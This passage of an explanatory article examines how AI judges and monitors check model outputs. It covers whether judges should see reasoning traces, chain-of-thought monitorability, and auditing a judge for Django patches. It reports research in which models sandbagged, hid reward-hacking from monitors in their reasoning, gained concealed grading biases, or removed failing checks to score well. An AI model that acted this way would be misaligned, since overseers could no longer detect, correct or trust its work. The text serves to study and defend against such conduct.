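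Aletheia scored 93% on 30 olympiad-level problems, more than Gemini Deep Think achieved with the same base model at any amount of computation tested. It answered fewer than 60% of a set of PhD-level exercises, but over 82% of those answers were right. These comparisons are between whole systems, and Aletheia also revises its work and can admit failure, so nobody knows how much of the improvement comes from hiding the Generator's thinking from the Verifier.

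The Verifier still let many errors through. In December 2025, the team ran Aletheia on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. It returned 212 candidate solutions, and mathematicians could definitively mark 200 of them right or wrong. Of these, 137 were fundamentally flawed. Right solutions to open problems are rare, so passing even a small share of the wrong ones can make most accepted solutions wrong. If we count one attempt per problem and assume that the Verifier rejected no right solutions, it passed about 22% of the wrong ones.

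Another 50 of the 200 solutions were technically correct but interpreted the problem in a way Erdős hadn't intended, often one that made it trivial. Hiding the Generator's thinking can't prevent this kind of error, because the Verifier reads the same ambiguous statement.

Newer base models did better on FirstProof, a set of ten research-level problems that mathematicians released in February 2026. In each of two runs, Aletheia offered solutions to the same six problems and none to the other four. Most of the experts consulted considered nine of the twelve solutions correct, though they disagreed about one of the nine.

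### A proof and the reasoning behind it

Aletheia's Verifier doesn't see the Generator's thinking, but it still sees an argument, because in mathematics the argument is the output. A proof has to convince a reader who sees nothing else, so a missing step is a flaw. A model doesn't write its private reasoning to that standard, and the trace can contain guesses and abandoned attempts. A judge that reads the trace may use it to fill a gap in the proof instead of reporting the gap.

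A judge should see the argument itself. If it sees only the final number in a physics solution, it will pass a faulty derivation that happens to reach the right number. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) tests models on finding errors in other models' reasoning about hard physics questions. It scores them on whether they detect an error and whether they locate the first one. Scoring location is useful because a model could do fairly well on detection alone by guessing that hard questions have more wrong answers.

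Private reasoning is also an uncertain guide to how a model reached its answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step of a mathematics solution contributed. They cut the solution off just before a step, had the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. They then did the same from just after the step. The difference is the step's advantage:

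A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the chance of reaching the original answer from the text so far, s, and Q(s, a) is that chance after the model adds step a. In one geometry solution, two steps both began "Alternatively, maybe" and then raised the possibility of an error. One did not change the chance of reaching the original answer, while the other identified a sign error in the position of a point and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

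Capable judges were better than a simple baseline at identifying the steps that mattered, but scored well below the best achievable score. A critic trained for the task came close to the best score on solutions with wrong answers, but did poorly on solutions with right ones. So a trace may help a judge find the source of a wrong answer, but a convincing trace is weak evidence that its steps produced the answer. The study used Qwen3 models with at most 8 billion parameters, mostly with their long-reasoning mode off, and results may differ for larger reasoning models.

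### When a strong judge can use the trace

Withholding the trace discards information, some of which a strong judge may be able to use. The trace is most likely to help when the judge can check its steps, as is often possible in algebra or code. It might then reveal an error that the judge would have taken much longer to find. Some of Tu's judges also recognised more right answers in mathematics when they saw the working, but they weren't allowed to do any working of their own, and a judge that can reason for itself has less to gain from seeing the trace.

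Reasoning traces can mislead even a strong judge, as DeepSeek's traces for factual questions misled Claude. A trace for a factual question mostly adds more assertions, and a judge that doesn't know the answer can't check those either.

The objection also holds when the trace contains something relevant that appears nowhere else, such as how an agent found the name of the job it cancelled. Even then, a better source may be available. A log of the agent's searches would show whether it looked the name up, whereas the trace contains only the agent's account. If the missing information is a step in an argument, the developer can ask the generator to include it in the output, where the judge can hold it to the same standard as the rest. A judge of correctness therefore needs the trace itself in fewer cases.

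### Detecting misconduct

A judge needs the reasoning trace much more when it is looking for misconduct, because the same action can be innocent or not depending on why the agent took it. For example, a monitor that sees only a failed attempt can't easily tell whether the model was unable to do the task or was sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of how much worse a monitor does without the reasoning. Astra performed a task, and the monitor, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered a question about what Astra had done. In some tests, the researchers added a hint to the task and asked whether the hint had influenced Astra's answer. In others, they asked which steps Astra had taken, or whether its output had some measurable property, such as exploiting a flaw in how a coding task was scored. The monitor saw only the reasoning,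 only the actions and final output, or everything. It did substantially better when it could see the reasoning than when it saw only the actions and final output.

A trace doesn't have to record everything to be useful in this way. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that can supply that fact can still follow the trace. The trace fails when it leaves out something the monitor can't supply, such as the influence of a hint.

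Final answers often omit influences that the reasoning acknowledges. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave open-weight models misleading hints and compared their reasoning with their answers. When the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence, the answer failed to mention it 55.4% of the time. The answer alone mentioned it in only 0.5% of cases. But in 11.8% of the cases where a hint did influence the model, neither text acknowledged it, so reading the reasoning would not have revealed the influence.

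Reading the reasoning may also help less with newer models. OpenAI found that Astra's traces revealed less than GPT-5.6 Sol's, mostly because they were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. In several tests, the gap largely closed when the traces were longer. It remained in a test with health questions, where a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers but the trace gave a seemingly independent rationale. Astra's actions and final outputs revealed somewhat more than Sol's, but a monitor that saw everything still generally did worse with Astra. Some of the differences came from flaws in the tests, so the overall direction is more reliable than any one result.

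Reading the trace can also cause false alarms. In a set of impossible coding tasks, the monitor treated some innocent runs by GPT-5.6 Sol as suspicious because the model had tried a shortcut and then undone it. A monitor also needs the actions to determine what the model did in the end. OpenAI's production monitor for Astra sees both the trace and the actions.

Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's prose from the classifier in Claude Code is compatible with this because the two systems have different jobs. Anthropic's classifier decides whether a command is dangerous and whether the user authorised it, and persuasive prose from the agent could lead it to approve a command it should block. OpenAI expects many highly destructive actions to be incriminating enough for a monitor to flag without the reasoning. A developer can use one judge that blocks dangerous commands without reading the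 trace and another that reads everything to look for subtler misconduct.

### Giving reward in training

A monitor can learn about a model's intentions from its reasoning trace only if training hasn't taught the model to leave them out. If the judge scores the reasoning, or just sees it while scoring the answer, training favours reasoning that makes a good impression. The Django agent could avoid a penalty for planning to ignore the integer 1 by no longer writing the plan down, which would make it harder to catch.

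In several experiments, training a model against a monitor made its reasoning less useful for monitoring. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) cites examples, including work by Baker and colleagues from 2025. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to pass the tests it could see while avoiding detection by a monitor that read its reasoning. They chose a version that often failed hidden tests and concealed this in its reasoning. A separate, fixed monitor then caught only 1.4% of the solutions that exploited the visible tests.

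Hiding the trace from the judge removes the direct pressure, but Yan and Hewitt found that rewards based on outputs alone can also produce uninformative reasoning. They trained three models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, on rewards that contradicted the prompt's instructions, and trained control models on rewards that matched them. GPT-5.6 Luna then read the reasoning, without the output, and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated task or something else.

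| What the prompt asked for | What the flawed reward favoured | Outputs that exploited the reward | Monitor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer within a word limit | An answer over the limit | 100% | 0.30 to 0.34 |
| Fair scores for two responses that people liked equally | A higher score for Gemini's response than for Claude's | 93% to 100% | 0.01 to 0.04 |
| Code that passes all the tests | Code that passes some tests but not all | 59% to 67% | 0.01 to 0.26 |

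The score is the share of traces from wrongly trained models that the monitor flagged, multiplied by the share of traces from control models that it did not flag. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that flags half of all traces at random scores 0.25, so most of these results are close to chance or worse. On average, the monitor flagged only 18% of the attempts that exploited the reward. Models sometimes reasoned mainly about how to stay within the length limit, then wrote three times as much as it allowed.

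The second task is especially troubling for the use of AI judges, because it turned the models into judges with a strong bias towards one model family, and the bias almost never showed in their reasoning. A developer who audited such a judge by reading its explanations would probably conclude that it was fair.

The experiment is deliberately extreme, because the rewards contradicted the prompts throughout training, whereas a real flaw might affect only some tasks. The behaviours are simple enough that a model may not need to reason about them, and a plan with many steps could be harder to leave out of the reasoning. In the word-limit task, a judge could have caught every violation by counting the words in the output. Still, the results show that reasoning traces can be uninformative even if they were never scored in training.

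Pressure to be brief can have a milder effect. Anwar and colleagues rewarded GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, for shorter reasoning on science questions. They then rated its reasoning with a method from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025). The ratings reflect whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the output. The average fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4.

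### Accidental exposure to graders

Developers sometimes expose a model's reasoning to graders by accident. Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward signal in around 8% of training episodes, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. This was at least the company's second such incident, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 were also affected. OpenAI later disclosed that it had built a system to scan for this problem and found that graders had seen the reasoning in some of its training runs.

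OpenAI concluded that the exposure probably hadn't done substantial harm. It found no easily measured difference between rewards from graders that saw the reasoning and rewards from graders that didn't, and monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected training. It also ran experiments in which it deliberately had graders score the reasoning. Nearly all of these experiments had more affected samples than the released models had, and the properties OpenAI measured didn't change much.

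Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined this argument in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The reviewer thought the evidence removed about 80% of the concern that the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern was a possible rare but important effect. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, graders saw the reasoning in 1.5% of attempts. If the model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of those, and the grader marked it down each time, only 15 attempts in a million would be affected. Average scores would look the same, but the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal. The reviewer put the chance of this kind of suppression at perhaps 3%.

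This possibility is hard to rule out because even a tiny share of frontier training may be larger than most published experiments. The reviewer also warned that accidental exposure is not the only threat. Models sometimes learn from the outputs of earlier models and could inherit uninformative reasoning that way. Guan and colleagues say OpenAI's policy for now is to avoid strong optimisation pressure directly on reasoning and to keep testing how informative the traces are.

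### Can training restore informative reasoning?

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), a group from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, called readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" in the subtitle of *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Some of the lost information seems to be recoverable, though. Anwar and colleagues reward a trace for making the model's output more predictable. If a model writes several traces z₁, z₂ and so on for the same prompt x, the reward for trace z and output o is:

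r = (1/L) × [log P(o | x, z) − log(average of P(o | x, zₖ))]

Here L is the length of the output, and the average covers all the traces for that prompt. If the output would be equally likely after any of them, the reward is zero, because a monitor could learn nothing from z about what the model will do. The calculation uses no monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to fool. The method also penalises changes in which outputs follow a given trace, so the model would incur a penalty for inventing a private code.

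With this training, the monitor caught 37.4% of the small Qwen model's exploits, up from 1.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Simply rewarding longer traces raised detection to just 3.9%. Even with the training, the monitor still missed more than 60% of the exploits.

Yan and Hewitt instead have a language model look at attempts with high and low rewards, guess what the reward favours, and add that guess to the prompt during training. The trained model then tends to mention the flawed reward in its reasoning, and the monitor's scores rise by 0.24 or 0.42 on average, depending on the measure. This makes the bad behaviour easier to notice and correct, but it doesn't correct the reward itself.

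### Designs between showing and hiding

A developer who wants some of the benefit of the trace can have the judge first give a verdict on the output alone, then read the trace and possibly revise the verdict. This requires a second call, but the developer gets a record of every change the trace caused. An earlier result gives some reason to withhold the trace at first, since Kimi-K2.5 resisted misleading prompts better when it hadn't read Qwen's reasoning about them.

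However, what a judge reads after its first verdict can still sway it. Cai's judges often reversed even confident rejections, so it makes sense to restrict revisions. For example, the judge could change a rejection to an acceptance only if the trace pointed it to a specific check that the output then passed.

Another option is to use two judges, one with the trace and one without, and accept an output only if both accept it. This can never accept more wrong answers than either judge would alone, but it also rejects every right answer that either judge rejects. It helps when the trace makes a judge lenient, but adds little when the trace makes it strict. From Tu's counts for Natural Questions, two copies of Qwen3-8B would have accepted 41% of Qwen's wrong answers, compared with 50% for the copy without the trace and 86% for the copy with it. Two copies of Claude would have accepted 7%, compared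 with 8% for the copy with the trace, and would have rejected at least 44% of the right answers.

Split views also suit training and monitoring. One judge can set the reward from the output, while another reads the reasoning and only reports what it finds. The drawback is that developers can't use those reports directly to correct the model. If they keep retraining until the reports look clean, they may select for models that hide their reasoning, even though no grader scored that reasoning. For monitoring, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* recommends flagging any difference between the thinking and the answer as a possible omission. That could flag many harmless omissions, because answers are usually much shorter than the thinking.

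A judge can also treat the trace as a list of claims and check each one against evidence. The check has to be thorough. Feng and colleagues found that their model rarely invented papers after they trained it to use web search, but it still misquoted real ones. In one case it credited a "classical result" to a 1976 paper that doesn't contain it. A judge that only confirmed the paper's existence would have passed the claim. Opening every source and running every calculation takes time, and is impossible when the judge lacks access to them. Claim checking also misses whatever the generator didn't think of. If the Django agent's trace never mentions the integer 1, the judge has no claim about it to check.

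Finally, the generator can write a short justification for the judge instead of sharing its private reasoning. Such justifications are quick to read, but they misled Cai's judges almost as much as the original traces did. If the judge also supplies the reward, training will favour justifications that persuade it. Justifications are also unreliable evidence of what influenced the model. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) asked models to explain their answers briefly, and some answers left out the influence of a cue that the model had openly discussed in its reasoning.

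A justification is safer when it gives the judge something to check and contains no argument that the work is correct. For the Django patch, the justification could be a command that runs the guard on a list of values. The judge could rerun the command and add its own values, including the integer 1.

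## Setting up an independent check in practice

Suppose a team uses a coding agent to resolve Django issues and wants an AI judge to decide which patches to merge. The team can test candidate judges on its own agent's patches. It can't choose one from published results, because those vary so much with the task, the generator and the prompt.

### Deciding which error costs more

The team should first estimate how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If the judge accepts the faulty `__isnull` patch, someone has to find and fix the bug after release. If it rejects a sound patch, an engineer might spend half an hour discovering that nothing is wrong. A missed defect could do thousands of times as much harm as a false alarm in code that handles logins, but the false alarm may do more harm in a prototype that the team will delete next week.

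NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, uses software that screens job applicants to show how priorities can differ. One firm may care most about not missing strong candidates, and another about filtering out weak ones. Writing the priority down before testing any judge helps keep a team from choosing whichever measure favours the judge it already likes.

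### Building the audit set

An *audit set* is a collection of outputs that the team already knows to be right or wrong. It should come from the agent's real work, since Khullar's judges looked much more accurate on another model's patches than on their own. In this section's invented example, the team checks the agent's last 1,000 patches and finds that 800 are sound and 200 are defective.

The labels shouldn't come from the candidate judges or their close relatives. The team can run official tests that the agent never saw, and have engineers examine patches without seeing any model's verdict. Counting a patch as sound because nobody has reported a bug in it would mislabel patches whose defects the current review misses, and those are the defects a new judge most needs to catch. If labelling every patch takes too much work, it is better to label a random sample thoroughly.

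Rare errors are hard to measure with a small audit set. If a judge misses none of 30 defective patches, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. With 200 defective patches, the limit would be about 1.5%. The team also needs separate patches for adjusting the judge's prompt, because a prompt tuned on the audit set will perform better there than on new work. NAAIMES suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and the rest for the final measurement, but adds that the absolute number of items matters more than the percentage. Our team tunes its prompts on older patches and keeps all 1,000 audit patches for the final test.

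### Checking that the judge can tell right from wrong

If a judge accepts sound and defective patches at the same rate, the accepted patches are no better than the agent's patches overall. The judge's verifier gain is zero, no matter how different it is from the agent. So the team should rule out judges that can't do the task before it considers independence.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) shows that this can rule out nearly every model available. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs for which one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. The best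 model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and the other 18 models were within the range expected from guessing.

Many of these judges were quite independent of the Claude model whose proposals they judged, since they came from OpenAI, Google, xAI and other companies. Yet the only judge to beat chance was another Claude model. Using a fresh conversation or a judge from a different developer can remove a source of shared error, but it doesn't give the judge an ability it lacks.

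The labels in *TASTE* are researchers' preferences, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which would succeed. With only 92 pairs, the score of 60% is barely distinguishable from chance. Patches are easier to judge than research proposals because a reviewer can run them, so the result doesn't mean that models are poor code reviewers. Even so, it suggests that a team can't assume a model is competent at a new task just because it does well on familiar benchmarks.

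The team has to test the judge's prompt and settings as well as the model. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), which tests whether models can identify unsound research proposals, Llama-3.3-70B caught 5.4% of the unsound ones with a standard prompt and passed every sound one. With a more aggressive prompt, it caught 55.6% but also rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. Fable 5 scored 48% on *TASTE* at a low reasoning effort and 60% at its maximum. If a team audits a judge at high effort and then deploys it at low effort to save money, the audit doesn't measure how well the deployed judge performs.

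### Measuring the overlap with the generator's errors

Every defective patch in the audit set is one of the agent's own errors, so a judge's false acceptance rate on these patches already includes the effect of any errors the judge shares with the agent. This rate is the figure to compare between candidate judges. It doesn't show why a judge misses defects, though, and the reason affects what the team can do about it.

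To find out, the team can have each candidate resolve the same issues itself, in a new conversation, and check whether it makes the agent's mistake. Suppose the team tests two candidates, a strong model from the agent's family and a weaker model from a different developer, and gets the following results.

| Invented results | Same-family judge | Outside judge |
|---|---|---|
| Defective patches accepted, out of 200 | 60 | 80 |
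| Sound patches rejected, out of 800 | 40 | 80 |
| Agent's mistakes that the model repeats in its own patch | 50 | 30 |
| Defective patches accepted where it repeats the mistake | 40 of 50 | 24 of 30 |
| Defective patches accepted where it doesn't | 20 of 150 | 56 of 170 |

The same-family judge accepts 80% of the mistakes it would have made itself and only 13% of the others. More time or a stricter prompt may do little to help it catch the errors it shares with the agent, so the team might add tests that don't depend on the model's knowledge. The outside judge shares fewer mistakes with the agent but accepts a third of the defects it wouldn't have introduced. It is a weaker reviewer, though it might improve if it could search the repository and run code.

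By these figures, the same-family judge is the better single choice because it misses fewer defects and raises fewer false alarms, even though judges from other families often do better in published studies. A rule requiring a judge from another company would have made the team choose the worse one.

### Choosing between one judge and two

The team could also use both judges, but it would then have to decide whether to reject a patch when either judge objects or only when both do. The result depends on how often the judges err on the same patches. Suppose both judges accept the same 36 defective patches and reject the same 16 sound ones. If their errors were independent, we would expect 24 and 4 such patches, respectively.

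Each review costs $0.50 with the same-family judge and $0.20 with the outside judge. The last two columns of the table give the total cost of reviews, missed defects and false alarms for two kinds of project. In a released product, a missed defect costs $500 and a false alarm $50. In an experimental branch, a missed defect costs $50 because later tests will catch it, while a false alarm costs $200 because it stops an agent working overnight.

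| Arrangement | Missed defects | False alarms | Cost of reviews | Total, released product | Total, experimental branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-family judge alone | 60 | 40 | $500 | $32,500 | $11,500 |
| Outside judge alone | 80 | 80 | $200 | $44,200 | $20,200 |
| Reject if either objects | 36 | 104 | $700 | $23,900 | $23,300 |
| Reject only if both object | 104 | 16 | $700 | $53,500 | $9,100 |

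For the released product, the cheapest option is to reject a patch when either judge objects. The outside judge is worse than the same-family judge at everything except price, but it catches 24 of the 60 defects that the same-family judge misses. For the experimental branch, the same rule is the most expensive option, and the cheapest is to reject a patch only when both judges object.

The cost of the reviews hardly matters here, so we can ignore it. Compared with using the same-family judge alone, rejecting when either judge objects prevents 24 missed defects but adds 64 false alarms, which is worthwhile if a missed defect is more than about 2.7 times as bad as a false alarm. Rejecting only when both judges object removes 24 false alarms but adds 44 missed defects, so it is worthwhile only if a false alarm is more than about 1.8 times as bad as a missed defect. Between those two thresholds,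 the same-family judge alone is the best option.

The second judge is useful because it catches defects the first judge missed. The outside judge catches 60% of all the defective patches but only 40% of those the same-family judge missed. Shared errors make the second opinion less valuable than the 60% figure suggests, just as they reduce the effective number of votes on a panel. If the outside judge had also accepted all 60 defective patches that the same-family judge missed, adding it would have produced only false alarms.

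Independence alone wouldn't justify the second judge either. A coin flip is independent and would catch about 30 of the 60 missed defects, more than the outside judge does, but it would raise false alarms to about 420. The total cost for the released product would be about $36,500, more than with the same-family judge alone.

A fair comparison should also test the same-family judge with a stricter prompt and with two separate reviews. If a stricter prompt could catch as many defects as the pair with no more than 104 false alarms, the team wouldn't need a second model. The audit set is just large enough to show that the second judge helps. It caught 24 more of the defective patches, or 12%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 17%. With only 20 defective patches and 2 additional catches, the interval would be about 3% to 30%.

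If reviews were more expensive, the team could save money by running the cheaper outside judge first. When either objection is enough, the same-family judge only needs to review the 800 patches that the outside judge accepts, so the total cost would be $600 instead of $700. When both must object, it only needs to review the 200 that the outside judge rejects, and the total would be $300. The final verdicts would be the same as if both judges had reviewed every patch.

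Another arrangement passes only a cheap judge's uncertain verdicts to a more expensive one. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this with classifiers that return probabilities and language models that cost 16 to 357 times as much. Even when they used the correct labels to choose the uncertainty cut-off, the combination was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge. The second judge was often wrong on the same items as the first, so this arrangement mainly saves money.

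### Keeping the result valid

Once the team has chosen a judge, it should fix what the judge sees: the patch, the requirements and access to the repository, in a new conversation without the agent's reasoning. Even a small addition can affect the judge's accuracy. The judges in *TASTE* were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered the prompt that inspired it, but they often did. When Baig and colleagues removed the prompt, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs of proposals written for the same prompt. The sample is small, and a code reviewer does need the requirements, but the result is a reason to repeat the audit if the team changes the judge's input.

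The judge also needs a new audit when either it or the agent is updated, because its error rates depend on both models. Li found that judges passed more failed patches when a more capable agent had written them. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, ask how long a specially trained judge stays useful as new models appear.

An out-of-date audit can make the agent look better than it is. In the example, the judge accepts 95% of sound patches and 30% of defective ones, so it accepts 82% of all patches. The team can work backwards from that figure to the share of sound patches:

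share of sound patches = (0.82 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 80%

Suppose a new version of the agent still gets 80% of its patches right, but the defects in the rest are subtler and the judge now accepts half of the defective patches. The judge's overall acceptance rate rises to 86%. If the team applies the same formula with the old error rates, it will conclude that 86% of the patches are sound, although the true share is still 80%.

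The judge can also change while its name stays the same. NAAIMES warns that providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example because they store its weights at lower precision or change a setting. The team can detect large changes by regularly running a small, fixed set of patches through the judge.

### Checks of a different kind

Checks that don't rely on a language model's judgment can catch errors that every available model shares. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues that self-improving agents need fixed, rule-based checks for this reason.

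The obvious way to check code is to run it. A script that tries small values of each basic Python type on the Django guard would include 0, 1 and 1.0, which all get past the guard. The script would show this even if nobody had thought of `1 == True`. A correct guard would check whether the value's type is Boolean instead of comparing the value with True and False.

The test's expected result still has to come from the requirements, not from the agent's reading of them. The team should also run its own copy of the tests in an environment the agent can't edit. NAAIMES lists ways models have scored well without solving a task, including removing failing checks and finding solution files left in the test environment.

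In mathematics, a formal proof checker such as Lean verifies that every step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules, so a persuasive explanation has no effect on it. But the checker only confirms the formal statement it receives, so a person must check that the statement expresses the intended problem. Otherwise a valid proof could solve the wrong problem, like Aletheia's solutions that were correct for an interpretation Erdős hadn't intended.

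Reference answers are useful if they come from an independent source. If another language model wrote them, they may contain the same mistake as the answer being judged, even though they look like outside evidence.

People are slower, but they can notice problems that nobody wrote a test for. For routine patches, spot checks are more practical than reviewing everything. They should include a random sample of patches that every judge accepted, because disagreements between judges never reveal the errors they share. In our example, the same-family judge accepts 820 patches, 60 of them defective. If engineers thoroughly examined a random 50 of these 820, they would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one defective patch.

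A language model can also run these checks itself. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) distinguishes between judges that base their verdict on the material they are given and judges that carry out explicit checks. When a judge carries out checks, its opinion affects which ones it chooses but not their results.

### How many human labels a judge can save

The team may also want to estimate what share of the agent's patches are sound, and hope that a judge can replace most of the human labels this requires. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that the saving is limited when the judge is no better than the model it evaluates.

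Some methods combine many cheap verdicts from an AI judge with a few human labels. One of them, *prediction-powered inference*, uses the labelled items to estimate the judge's bias and then subtracts it. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of 10,000 new patches. Engineers label another 200 and find that 72% are sound, while the judge accepts 82% of them. The judge's acceptance rate is therefore about 10 points too high, and the corrected estimate is that about 70% of the new patches are sound.

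This removes the bias on average, but the correction is only as precise as the small labelled sample allows. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. Even with an unlimited number of verdicts, the most by which a judge can multiply the effective number of human labels is:

maximum factor = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model's answers. The factor is then at most 2, so a team that would have needed 1,000 human labels still needs at least 500. They prove that this limit holds for every unbiased method that uses yes-or-no verdicts on randomly sampled items.

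High agreement with human labels doesn't make a judge reliable. When most patches are sound, a judge that accepts every patch agrees with most labels. A judge with 90% agreement could also rate one model 10 points too high and another 10 points too low, so without further information we couldn't rely on its ranking of two models unless their scores differed by more than 20 points.

The ranking can even reverse completely. Suppose several models correctly answer every yes-or-no question the judge gets right, and some it gets wrong. If the judge's answers are the answer key, each additional correct answer counts as a mistake, and the best model comes last.

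In experiments with the MMLU and MT-Bench benchmarks, yes-or-no verdicts never saved more than a factor of two, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. The models are old, but the proof doesn't depend on them. The limit can also be a useful guide when the judge is somewhat better than the generator. In our example, the same-family judge is right on 90% of patches and the agent on 80%, yet the factor is still only about 1.8 (ρ² is 0.46).

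A judge can save more human labels when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when the developer has enough data to train a specialised judge. The limit concerns a model's average score, not the value of reviewing each patch, so a judge that saves few labels may still catch 140 of 200 defects before release. But the team will probably still have to pay for human labels each time it repeats the audit.

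### Why the reward judge should not be the final test

If a judge's verdicts are the reward in training, the agent learns to produce whatever that judge accepts. Some of this will be better code and some will exploit the judge's mistakes, and the judge can't tell them apart because it accepts both. Its false acceptance rate measured before training therefore no longer applies.

Suppose the judge's acceptance rate rises from 82% to 95% during training, while the share of patches that pass a separate set of tests rises only from 80% to 83%. Most of the apparent improvement may then come from the model learning what the judge accepts. A team that looked only at the reward would see a large improvement and miss this discrepancy.

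Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wants. This gives some reason for concern, but it is one commentator's impression and doesn't establish that training against AI graders caused the behaviour.

The final test should use a *held-out judge*, one that had no part in producing the agent. A judge from another model family may still share some of the reward judge's errors, so an agent that has learned to fool one may also fool the other. Human labels and tests that the agent has never encountered are safer, so the final test should preferably include some of these too.

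Using a judge to select outputs or agents reduces its value as a test, just as training against it does. *Agent-as-a-Judge* notes that developers also use judges to filter synthetic training data. A team might also have an agent retry until a judge accepts its patch, or pick the version of the agent that scores best. In each case, the outputs that remain include those that benefit from the judge's errors, so a second verdict from the same judge adds little. A held-out judge also stops being held out if the team keeps using it to choose between versions.

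### What developers and official bodies do in 2026

Coding tools now often include an automatic review, but the reviewer sometimes uses the same underlying model as the code generator. OpenAI's internal reviewer does this, while Anthropic's auto mode restricts the information given to the judge.

System cards, which developers publish to describe a model's capabilities and risks, sometimes record corrections to their evaluations. In September 2026, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a health benchmark, because it had misconfigured the evaluation. It also updated some of its alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has a change log. Recording these changes is good practice because readers could otherwise mistake a change in the grading for a change in the model.

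Official guidance covers much of the procedure described here but gives less attention to independence. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, invited comments on a draft of voluntary practices until March 31, 2026. NAAIMES builds on that draft. It calls for evaluators to compare a judge's verdicts with human verdicts on a representative sample, check the judge for bias and consider whether a rule-based grader would be better. It also suggests using several judges or rubrics, and mentions prediction-powered inference as a way to improve reliability.

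NAAIMES advises using the same grader for every model in a comparison. This prevents differences in grading standards, but a grader related to one of the models may still treat them unequally. An evaluator can repeat the whole comparison with an unrelated grader to see whether the ranking changes. NAAIMES also suggests measuring how far judges agree, which helps find unclear criteria but can't rule out errors the judges share. It doesn't advise choosing a judge from a different family than the model under test.

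Open tools make some of this easier. NAAIMES names Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, and Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. Both run evaluations and record the results in a standard way. They reduce programming errors, but the evaluator still has to choose and audit the judge.

NIST has also started a programme that tests models on data they haven't seen, beginning with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Unseen questions prevent a model from memorising the answers, but if an AI judge marks the responses, the judge's errors need a separate check.

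### What to disclose about the judge

Readers can't assess an evaluation if they are told only that "an AI model" graded the answers. Some recent papers disclose much more. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* states that a model labelled 39 of its 54 code-quality examples, that every agent and judge came from one model family, and that each pass rate came from a single run. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a study of what judges need to see, reports that no person audited its scoring decisions. It also identifies the results that don't depend on the small language model used for matching, and recommends giving those more weight.

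For the Django team, a useful disclosure would include the following.

| What to report | Example for the Django patches |
|---|---|
| The exact judge | Model version, provider, date, full prompt, reasoning effort and tools |
| Its relation to the generator | Same developer and base model, with any known training on each other's outputs |
| What it saw | The patch, requirements and repository, but not the agent's reasoning |
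| The audit set | 1,000 recent patches, labelled by unseen tests and engineers who didn't see the judges' verdicts |
| Both error rates | 60 of 200 defective patches accepted and 40 of 800 sound patches rejected, with confidence intervals |
| How verdicts were combined | Reject if either judge objects, with 36 defects that both judges missed |
| Stability | How often the verdict changed when the judge reviewed the same patch again |
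| Other uses of the judge | Whether it supplied rewards, filtered training data or helped select the agent |
| Checks without a language model | Which tests ran, and how many accepted patches engineers examined |

The team should also release each judge's verdict on every patch if confidentiality allows. Readers can't tell from the totals alone whether two judges missed the same defects. Another developer could also use the individual verdicts to test a new judge on the same patches and count how many it catches of the 36 defects that both judges missed.
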